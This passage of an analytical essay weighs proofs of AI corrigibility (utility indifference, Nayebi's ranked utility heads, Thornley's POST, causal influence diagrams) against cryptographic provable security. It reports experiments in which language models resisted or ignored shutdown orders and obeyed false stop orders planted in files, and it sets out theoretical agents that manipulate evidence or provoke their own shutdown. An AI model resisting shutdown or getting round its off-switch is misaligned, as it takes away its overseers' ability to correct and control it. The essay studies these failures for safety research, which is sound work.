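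This makes the condition too easy to meet. Suppose a program learns from medical records and recommends a fatal dose to every patient. It meets the condition, because the verifier receives each patient's record and the correct dose but never the recommendation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a verifier limited to states is just as general, which is usually true because a designer can record actions as part of the state. But if the state included this program's answers, they would change what the verifier receives, and the proof would fail. The theorem shows that the learner can't tamper with its examples, but it doesn't show that what the learner learns is harmless.

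It also requires that the learner's answers never influence later data. Krueger and colleagues tested learners on a prediction problem in which one kind of wrong answer made later questions easier to answer correctly. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

For reinforcement learning in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that a person check a random sample of the policy's runs. If the sample contains $\log(1/\nu)/\delta$ runs and all are acceptable, we can be confident at level $1-\nu$ that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the policy's runs are bad. For 99% confidence that at most one run in 1,000 is bad, the person must check about 4,600. The person must also be able to recognise a bad run, which the researchers admit may be impossible. For example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy might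 slowly make them less intelligent, and the simulator might not show it. The researchers describe reinforcement learning in the real world as categorically unsafe, so their assurance doesn't cover an agent that can reach its own off-switch while it learns.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also earn a high reward throughout training and then skilfully pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this with agents trained on Procgen, a collection of computer-generated worlds designed to teach skills that carry over to new situations. Slight changes to the worlds still made the agents fail in this way.

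Suppose a robot earns reward for reaching a charger, and in every training building the charger is next to the exit. A robot that looks for exits earns as much as one that looks for chargers, so the reward can't determine which one training produces. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this problem arises only if training isn't varied enough or if a substitute goal correlates with the intended one during training. More varied training helped in the Procgen experiments. Greater capability may not help, since *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that an agent with a better model of the world may pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

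Changing what training optimises can help prevent goal misgeneralization even if the reward stays the same. Suppose the charger is next to the exit in 999 of 1,000 training buildings. A robot that looks for exits instead of the charger has an average regret of only 0.001, but a regret of 1 in the remaining building, where it fails completely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. This is again the difference between a Bayesian and a frequentist guarantee. In the paper's grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

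### Language models that are told to stop

Experiments on language models can show how different models respond to the same task and the same order to stop. They can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the models also differ in their data and training rewards.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials and gives a higher maximum rate, 97%.

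Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the finding as a possible "survival drive". Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a simpler explanation, that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. DeepMind researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version of the instructions, and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

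| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 samples with each of the two clearest versions. All three models complied every time when the order came after they had finished the task. Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

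Thorstad adds that the persistent resistance came mostly from one model and that the task involved no serious harm. He thinks the study provides little evidence about whether people could shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a survival drive was never the main worry. The commenter argued that an AI that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already an example of instrumental convergence, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task.

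The commenter is right that explaining the behavior by ambiguity doesn't remove the concern, since the theorems on shutdown avoidance don't assume a desire to survive either. But Google DeepMind's results show that one trained model can resist or comply depending on a few sentences. A perfect record over 1,000 episodes also doesn't rule out rare failures. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, even for that one task.

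The newest test covers more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted orders to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

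Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In another test, they hid a false order to stop in a file the model was reading, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, command-line tasks | Failed to stop, real sessions | Failed to stop, command-line tasks, no signature check | Obeyed a false order (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
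| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, a model that keeps working may be resisting its operator or sensibly ignoring a stranger. Fable 5, for instance, ignored nearly a quarter of genuine orders but obeyed only one false one. The check resolves much of this ambiguity. In the real sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

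Some of those failures look like clumsiness. In 18.5% of the failures that Biyani and colleagues classified by stated reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In another 26%, it put the task first. In one case, Kimi K3 received a warning that its budget was nearly exhausted, with an order to stop, and decided to finish the repair quickly. These stated reasons may not be the real causes.

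### What a proven bound would have to cover

Q-learning and Sarsa can have the same reward, world and operator, yet only Sarsa learns to avoid being interrupted, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether an agent is safe. This doesn't refute Kosoy's claim, which also requires a proven bound for the particular algorithm. But the bound has to closely match the system people use. For example, a bound for Krueger's simple learner would not cover the same learner with population-based training added.

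The regret bound also has to hold in the environments where the system is used. The Procgen agents could have had almost no regret in training and still failed in the altered worlds. A bound that covered those worlds would have ruled out these agents. An agent must also be able to match the benchmark while accepting shutdown.

For the language models, testing can't easily replace such a bound. By the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a model resists at most one order in a million would take about 4.6 million orders without a failure. Those orders would also have to be typical of the model's use, since failure rates can vary by task. Qwen's was 13 times as high on the command-line tasks as on the software repairs. If Byrnes is right about Lemma 1, proving the bound would first require an argument about the model's goals.

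## What does a proof that names the failure modes look like?

A proof that names the failure modes starts by defining them in the model. For the off-switch problem, researchers must specify exactly what the agent must not do, then find a score or a set of preferences that gives the agent no reason to do it.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

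1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The proof starts with two utility functions. $U_N$, which the programmers may have got wrong, scores ordinary work, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The simplest combination applies $U_S$ if someone presses the shutdown button and $U_N$ if nobody does, but it's hard to balance the two so that the agent neither resists nor provokes shutdown. Suppose that working is worth 10 and people press the button with probability 0.3. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either makes its work worth 1 less. It resists shutdown if shutting down is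 worth less than 5.5, and provokes it if shutting down is worth more than about 10.2. If interfering makes its work worth only 0.01 less, the safe range between those limits shrinks to about 9.96 to 10.002. Provoking shutdown can be as dangerous as resisting it, since an agent that can't reach its button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

Designers can't find the right value in advance because they can't foresee the best policies open to the agent, as the wiki entry *utility indifference* explains. The entry credits Stuart Armstrong with the first proposed solution, which adjusts the value automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the agent's utility after a first action $a$ is

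$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if someone does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};a].$$

The term $f(a)$ is the value the agent would expect from continuing to work minus the value it expects from shutting down. If work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1, $f(a)$ adds 9 to the value of shutting down, so the agent expects 10 either way. If the agent wins a lottery that makes its work worth 1,000, $f(a)$ rises to keep the two options equal.

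Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any work just to change the probability of a press. The proof mentions the button but doesn't list ways to tamper with it, so it covers both cutting a wire and lying to the programmers, if the agent would have to give up some work to do them.

Even so, they reject the construction for two reasons. The first is that the agent has no incentive to make its helpers obey. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would take work that lowers its utility by 0.01. If it skips this work, pressing the button leaves the machines running, which has a value of −1,000,000 under $U_S$. The term $f$ then rises by enough to cancel the whole loss, so the agent is 0.01 better off for skipping the work.

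The second reason is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads it to manipulate the evidence. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, then whenever nobody presses the button, the coin has landed heads. The agent's formula gives 10 for this plan, so it builds the arm. A more capable agent might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, to make people shut it down.

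Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem. The problem with helpers seems harder to them, because it comes from the compensating utility itself. Armstrong's version avoids it but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) reports more success with a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but stronger forces in a hostile one could still break it.

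Soares and colleagues object to penalising each failure because an agent with a reason to deceive would then search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. This is a strong argument against relying on a list of failures, and it comes from researchers who name failure modes explicitly in their own work.

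### Five scores in strict order

Nayebi uses penalties anyway, but keeps them separate from the task and gives them priority over it. He restates the five conditions as S1 to S5 and scores the agent on five "utility heads".

| Head | What it scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 8 |
| Switch access | Up to −1 for changing the chance that the switch works | 5 |
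| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Up to −1 for changing the prospects of various other goals | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, here between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The agent maximises the weighted total, so the weights have to be far enough apart that gains on lower heads can't make up for a failure on a higher one. The example weights meet Nayebi's conditions if the impact head gives every move either 0 or −1.

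His first theorem concerns a single round in which the human and the agent may know different things. Every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the switch working, doesn't lie and minimizes its impact. It does the task as well as possible within those limits.

To prove this, Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces those actions with waiting. With the example weights, this gains 16 points on deference and loses at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task. The net gain is at least 3 points, so the original policy wasn't optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the human being rational or well informed, unlike the incentive to wait in the original off-switch game.

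Nayebi had proved that no single reward function could meet all five conditions across a class of worlds that allow reward tampering. His weighted total is also a single number, but that result doesn't rule it out, partly because no move in his game replaces the five heads with a larger reward. The version Nayebi published in 2026 adds a penalty for changing the agent's values, but places it in the impact head, which ranks fourth.

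### When the agent learns a head wrongly

A real agent would have to learn these heads from data. Suppose it knows that the human will stop its plan if it waits for approval. The plan scores 1 on the task if it goes ahead and −1 if it is stopped. Suppose also that acting without approval would do no other harm, so only the deference and task heads matter. Adding the deference term to the task term, the correct totals are 8 − 1 = 7 for waiting and −8 + 1 = −7 for acting.

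| Learned deference score for acting | Total for waiting | Total for acting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 7 | −7 | Waits |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Waits |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6.6 | Waits |
| 0.8 | 7 | 7.4 | Acts |

The task takes priority once the learned score for acting rises above 0.75, an error of 1.75 on a scale 2 points long. The heavy weight therefore protects against a fairly inaccurate head, but not against one that mistakes an unapproved action for waiting. Even a weight of 80 raises the threshold only to 0.975.

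An average over many cases can hide such a mistake. If the head gives +1 instead of −1 to one case in 10,000 and is otherwise perfect, its mean squared error is only 0.0004. But an agent that searches for high-scoring actions will tend to find that case. Although Nayebi's abstract refers to mean squared error, his theorems assume a limit on the largest error in any possible case. For one round, he proves

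$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big).$$

A failure here means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact. The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the least the agent loses by failing on deference, truthfulness and impact, respectively. With the example weights, they are 3, 3 and 1. Even with perfect planning, the largest error in the learned total, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, must be at most 0.0015 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. If all of this error came from the deference head, that head would have to be accurate to within 0.0002 in every case.

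The planning error $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the agent's regret, the gap between its true total score and the best possible one. The proof divides that regret by the score lost in a failure, just as the implicit argument divides $e$ by $c$. Nayebi names the failures so that he can build a score that drops a lot when they happen, but he still needs a regret bound for the learner. If Byrnes is right that nobody can prove such a bound without first dealing with the learner's goals, this proof has the same gap as Kosoy's.

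### Many rounds and many copies

Nayebi's third theorem covers $T$ rounds, with each round's score counting $\gamma$ times as much as the previous one's. A late failure adds little to discounted regret, so the limit on failure has to grow with every round:

$$\Pr(\text{any failure})\le C_\Delta\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

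The constant $C_\Delta$ depends on the margins. Each margin must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights when the task score is at most 1. Otherwise, the agent might accept a penalty now for later rewards. Nayebi says that this condition can be met for $\gamma$ up to 1/3 in the most favourable case, but his ranking of the heads makes it much stricter. If the smallest of the three margins is $m$, the second, third and fourth weights must each be at least $m$, and the first at least $2m$. Then $B_{\max}$ is at least $5m$, so $m$ must exceed $10m\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/11. With the example weights, $\gamma$ must be below about 0.02.

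An agent like this gives almost no weight to anything after the current round. Even at $\gamma=1/11$, the sum in the formula reaches about 2.6 billion after ten rounds, so the errors would have to be minute for the bound to be informative. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards for larger values of $\gamma$, but clipping them to the same range in every round also limits what the agent can lose in the current round, so the condition still can't hold when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more.

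The theorem's other guarantees are weak too. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If the agent commits none of the named failures, the theorem shows only that the meter has less than a 96% chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds. Another guarantee is that the human will be better off than if the agent had shut down at once. It allows no error and requires the task score to be as high as possible in every safe round.

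Nayebi handles self-copying by defining every copy to inherit the five heads exactly. This meets the fourth condition for copies, but it doesn't settle the heavy machinery case, where the agent writes new software without those heads. The impact head might penalise writing such software, depending on which other goals it tracks.

The impact head can also miss slow changes. It builds on a method from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which describes an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. A one-step penalty compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing now. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so the measured difference is small. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 100. Comparing over more steps fixes this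 example, but Nayebi's head uses the one-step comparison.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five heads, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could check if the altered agent will ever misbehave. He proves that no algorithm can do this for every agent and environment. For any program, we could build an agent that runs it harmlessly and misbehaves if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do. He extends the result to checkers that use existing oversight methods, such as debates between AIs. Like Gumbau Mezquita's claim about AGI, this result doesn't rule out designing an agent together with a proof of its safety.

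Nayebi also claims that an efficient test can check whether an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps. The test runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and passes the agent if the measured failure rate is below one quarter. But he defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of failure. An agent that fails in 10% of runs would usually pass, so his proof doesn't establish the claim.

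### Removing the preference about shutdown

Thornley asks for less than Soares and colleagues do. His agent should shut down when someone presses the button, avoid trying to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

He proves that an agent will interfere with its button if it cares whether anyone presses it, but the proof makes several assumptions about the agent's preferences. One is that they are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad notes that some natural responses involve rejecting this last assumption. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when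 told to. Nayebi's deference head also violates this assumption, because it penalises acting without approval whatever the outcome.

Thornley's own solution is an agent with *incomplete* preferences, which sometimes has no preference between two outcomes even though it doesn't value them equally. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, and calls this POST. A delivery robot of this kind prefers delivering six parcels in an hour to delivering five in an hour. But it has no preference between delivering five parcels in one hour and 50 parcels in ten hours.

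Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between those two outcomes, one more parcel in the first hour would make it prefer the shorter day. A robot with a POST preference gap still has no preference after the extra parcel. Designers therefore don't have to balance the value of shutdown as precisely as utility indifference requires.

Thornley proves that, when outcomes are uncertain, POST and some further conditions lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, suppose the robot can give up one parcel to interfere with its button, and it gives the two lengths equal weight.

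| Choice | Parcels in one hour | Parcels in ten hours | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Ordinary agent's score | POST agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 50 | 90% | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Interfere | 4 | 49 | 10% | 44.5 | 26.5 |

The ordinary agent interferes with the button because a long day is worth so much more than a short one. The POST agent ignores the change in probability and considers only the parcel it would lose by interfering, so it doesn't interfere. If interfering lost no parcels, though, this rule would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

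The coin problem could also return. Suppose a long day is worth 50 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while a short day is always worth 5. If the agent arranges an early shutdown on tails, every remaining long day is worth 50. An agent that averages the value of each length would count this as an improvement. To avoid this, it would need to distinguish the effects of its action from what the day's length reveals about the coin, as Soares and colleagues suggested for their own agent.

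In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and four co-authors train simple agents in grid worlds to choose at random between long and short histories. The agent plays several rounds without remembering earlier ones, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version with two rounds, repeating a length might cut the second reward from 1 to 0.9. An agent that always chooses the long history then earns 1.9 in total, and one that tosses a coin each round averages 1.95. The agent still has to perform well within each length to earn the full reward.

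The trained agents learned to choose at random and to pursue their goals well. This shows the training can work in small worlds, but random choice is only indirect evidence that an agent has no preference about shutdown. A more capable system might choose at random for some other reason, then resist shutdown when the stakes change. Thornley's theorem applies to an agent that already has the right preferences, and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

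### Reading incentives from a diagram

Tom Everitt and colleagues have developed a more general test that uses a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for each decision, each event and each part of the score, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over an event if it could improve its score by influencing that event. In a diagram with one decision, the agent can have this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the event and from the event to the score.

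For a delivery robot, the chain might run from its decision to the button, then to whether it keeps working, and then to the number of parcels it delivers, so the robot may have an incentive to control the button. Designers can remove the incentive by putting the button out of the robot's reach, which breaks the first link. They can also change the score so that it no longer depends on the button, as some forms of utility indifference do.

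If the diagram has no such chain, the agent has no incentive to control the button, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. Designers can check for a chain before they train anything. If there is one, some choice of probabilities and rewards creates the incentive, but the actual ones may not.

The result is only as reliable as the diagram. Suppose the designers put the button out of the robot's reach but forget that the robot can talk to the person who presses it. The diagram would lack an arrow from the robot's decision to that person, and the test would wrongly show no incentive. The test also assumes that the agent makes the best decision for its score, which a trained network may not do.

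Even a correct diagram shows only whether the agent has a reason to control the button. An agent without such a reason might still break the button by accident, or fail to repair it. Obeying the button also doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the human approves every plan without checking it. The agent always waits for approval, but its plan is worth −2 and shutting down would have been worth −1. Ryan Carey and Everitt prove that the human benefits on average under three conditions: the agent obeys, the human stops any plan that looks worse than shutdown, and shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

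### Is corrigibility too unnatural to define?

Kosoy's main objection to this line of work is that corrigibility is not an especially natural concept, so it is hard to formalise. If she is right, each construction will capture somebody's list of good behaviours, and an agent may fail in some way that the list omits. The four constructions do cover different failures and make different assumptions about learning.

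| Construction | Failures it names | Failures it can miss | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Resisting or provoking shutdown | Disobedient helpers, manipulated evidence | It maximises the designed utility exactly |
| Nayebi's five heads | Unapproved action, a disabled switch, lies, side effects, disobedient copies | Misleading truths, slow changes, overwritten heads | Every learned head is accurate in every case, and planning is nearly perfect |
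| Thornley's POST | Paying to change when shutdown happens | Free interference, harm done during ordinary work | Training gives it the right preferences |
| Causal influence diagrams | Incentives to control anything in the diagram | Accidental damage, anything the diagram omits | It makes the best decision for its score |

Researchers also disagree about what corrigibility requires. Soares et al. and Thornley both say that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage people to stop it. Soares et al. also include repairing broken safety measures in their broader description of corrigibility, but this isn't one of Thornley's three conditions.

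Part of the difficulty is defining shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button while it is constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely could take days, during which part of the agent would have to keep running. They assume that the programmers have a suitable $U_S$, and admit that this is unrealistic.

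The best reply to Kosoy is that several of these constructions agree on a small part of corrigibility. Utility indifference, POST and the absence of a control incentive differ mathematically, but all are meant to describe an agent that won't make sacrifices to influence its shutdown button. This agreement is some evidence that this part of corrigibility is natural, and the proofs show that researchers can state it precisely.

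Corrigibility also requires the agent to make sacrifices to keep the button working. For instance, it should take time to make its helpers stoppable, even if this slows its work. An agent that is merely indifferent to the button has no reason to do that. Soares and colleagues don't know how much the agent should sacrifice. If it had to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

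Nayebi's ranking puts a working off switch above any amount of useful work. This makes the requirement precise, but the designer chooses the ranking rather than deriving it from a more basic definition of corrigibility. Nayebi says his framework turns corrigibility from an "underspecified philosophical ideal" into a design principle that people can audit. He does this for the five scores he defines, but hasn't shown that they cover everything people want from a corrigible agent.

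Kosoy's objection therefore remains strong against corrigibility as a whole, but is much weaker against the narrower aim of an agent that won't give anything up to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Her own criterion, which can allow an AI to refuse shutdown, doesn't guarantee even this narrower aim.

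## Have proofs that list no attacks held up in cryptography and software?

Every construction for corrigibility can miss failures that its definitions leave out. Kosoy defends the implicit approach mainly by arguing that a proof doesn't have to list the failures it rules out. When Byrnes complained in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* that her off-switch argument seemed "too easy", she answered that cryptographers prove protocols secure against every attack their model allows, without listing any. Cryptographers and programmers have relied on such proofs for decades, so we can check how well they have held up.

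### One theorem for every attacker

Most cryptographic proofs work by *reduction*. The prover shows that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve.

For example, suppose a user picks a long random number $x$ and gives a server $y=f(x)$, where $f$ is a *one-way function*, meaning it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To log in once, she sends $x$, and the server checks that $f(x)=y$. A thief who copies the server's records learns only $y$. To log in as her, he must find a number that $f$ turns into $y$, which means reversing $f$. The proof holds whether he guesses at random or uses a method nobody has invented yet.

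If the server has $n$ users and the thief is happy with any account, the prover needs one more step. She imagines a solver that hides the $y$ it wants to reverse among $n-1$ records it made up itself, then runs the thief's method. The thief breaks into the account with the hidden record at least one time in $n$ that he succeeds, so

$$\Pr(\text{thief enters some account})\le n\cdot\Pr(\text{solver reverses }f).$$

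If the best solver has one chance in a billion and there are a million users, the thief's chance is at most one in a thousand. Cryptographers call this loss a *tightness gap*. A large gap can make a correct theorem useless in practice, much as UCRL2's constants make its regret bound uninformative for billions of steps.

Kosoy told Byrnes that proofs listing no attacks take a lot of hard work and still rest on assumptions that nobody can prove, such as the existence of one-way functions.

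In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) argues that a proof should cover every strategy because the attacker acts after the designer has finished, usually in a way the designer didn't foresee. He concludes that the only justifiable assumptions about attackers concern their computing power. Cryptographers still have to assume something, and Goldreich explains that they assume simple claims, such as that some function is hard to reverse, rather than the security of the whole system, because people can judge a simple claim much better than a claim about a complicated system.

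The theorem doesn't protect a user who breaks its assumptions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of someone who uses their birthday as a password. The function is still one-way, but $x$ isn't random. If $x$ is a date from the past 100 years, the thief needs at most about 36,500 guesses.

### Naming a harm or describing an ideal

A security proof needs a definition of security. A *game-based* definition describes a contest that the attacker must not win. For encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than a coin toss. For digital signatures, the attacker can request signatures on any messages and wins by forging a signature on a new one.

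A game defines one kind of harm but no methods, so a proof covers every way of causing that harm and doesn't cover other harms. In the signature game, which dates from 1984, an attacker wins by forging a signature. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe an online lottery that a proof based on this game fails to protect. Alice signs her numbers and wins. With some signature schemes, Bob can then create a key of his own that makes her signature look like his, and claim the prize. He hasn't forged anything, so he hasn't won the game. In 2015 this weakness turned up in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The developers fixed it before release.

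A *simulation-based* definition describes an ideal instead. In an ideal sealed-bid auction, the bidders hand their bids to an honest auctioneer, who announces only the winner and the price. In the real auction there is no auctioneer, and the bidders' computers exchange messages. The real protocol is secure if, for every feasible attacker, there is a *simulator* that takes part in the ideal auction and produces results that nobody can tell apart from the attacker's. For any feasible yes-or-no test $D$ of what happened,

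$$\big|\Pr(D=\text{yes in the real auction})-\Pr(D=\text{yes in the ideal one})\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The definition excludes attacks that it doesn't mention. For example, an attacker who learned the losing bids, or who chose his bid after seeing the others, would have no simulator, because neither is possible in the ideal auction.

Nayebi's five heads resemble a set of games, while Kosoy's approach is closer to a simulation-based definition, because a regret bound also compares a real system with an ideal one. But a regret bound is weaker than a simulation guarantee, because it compares only their scores. Suppose the ideal agent never disables its switch, and let $D$ be the test of whether the real agent does. A simulation guarantee with $\varepsilon=0.01$ limits the probability that the real agent disables its switch to 1%, even if the switch has no effect on the score. A regret bound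 of 0.01 sets no such limit for the delivery robot, because disabling the switch barely changes its score. Kosoy's analogy therefore holds only for harms that the objective penalises heavily enough.

A definition can also turn out to exclude nothing. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes a man who believed that a formula meant his operating system had no leaks. The post's author proved on a blackboard that the formula was true of every function. The safety condition of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has a similar weakness, because every learner that learns from a fixed set of examples passes it.

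### How the proofs failed

The best-known critics of these proofs are the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often leads to misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* published it as a position paper in 2007, and the journal's *Editor's Note* (2007) reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Goldreich called the paper's claims "utterly wrong". He accused Koblitz and Menezes of trusting intuition over rigorous analysis, which he considers especially dangerous when an attacker is looking for whatever the designer's intuition missed.

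The two sides partly agree. Koblitz and Menezes accept that a proof can rule out whole categories of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the rest. They prefer to call such a proof an "argument", because non-specialists take "proof" to mean certainty. Their 2019 overview covers many systems that had security proofs but turned out to be vulnerable.

One such proof concerned Bluetooth, the short-range wireless standard. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that nobody has altered them. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method was secure. His version checked both coordinates, but the real standard checked only one. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder who altered the unchecked coordinate could learn the key a quarter of the time.

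In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the encryption method used in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, was secure, but his model left out the padding that fills messages up to a standard length. Two years later, other researchers used a server's reactions to bad padding to recover parts of messages. The designers changed the protocol, and a new proof in 2011 included padding but assumed that an attacker couldn't tell why a server had rejected a message. In 2013 researchers worked out the reason from tiny differences in timing. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this encryption method. Neither attack contradicted a theorem, because each used something the model had left out.

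Other proofs were wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable examples for protocols of practical importance, seven of them from the proceedings of two leading conferences. An error in the proof for OAEP, a padding scheme for public-key encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame such errors on rushed reviewing and the pressure to publish. A flawed proof doesn't always mean that the protocol is insecure, since the proof may be repairable. But OCB2, an encryption scheme published in 2004 with a flawed proof, became an international standard in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018.

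Some assumptions were also false. Researchers based many new protocols on multilinear maps, a construction from 2013. They proposed four versions of the assumption they needed, but others later refuted all four.

However, an unrealistic assumption can be harmless. Many proofs treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, as a box that gives random answers. No real hash function works like this, yet Koblitz and Menezes find no convincing case in more than two decades where this idealisation caused a realistic protocol to fail. Lindell's proof also used an idealisation, treating points on the curve as abstract objects without coordinates, but this one was dangerous because an attacker could use the coordinates.

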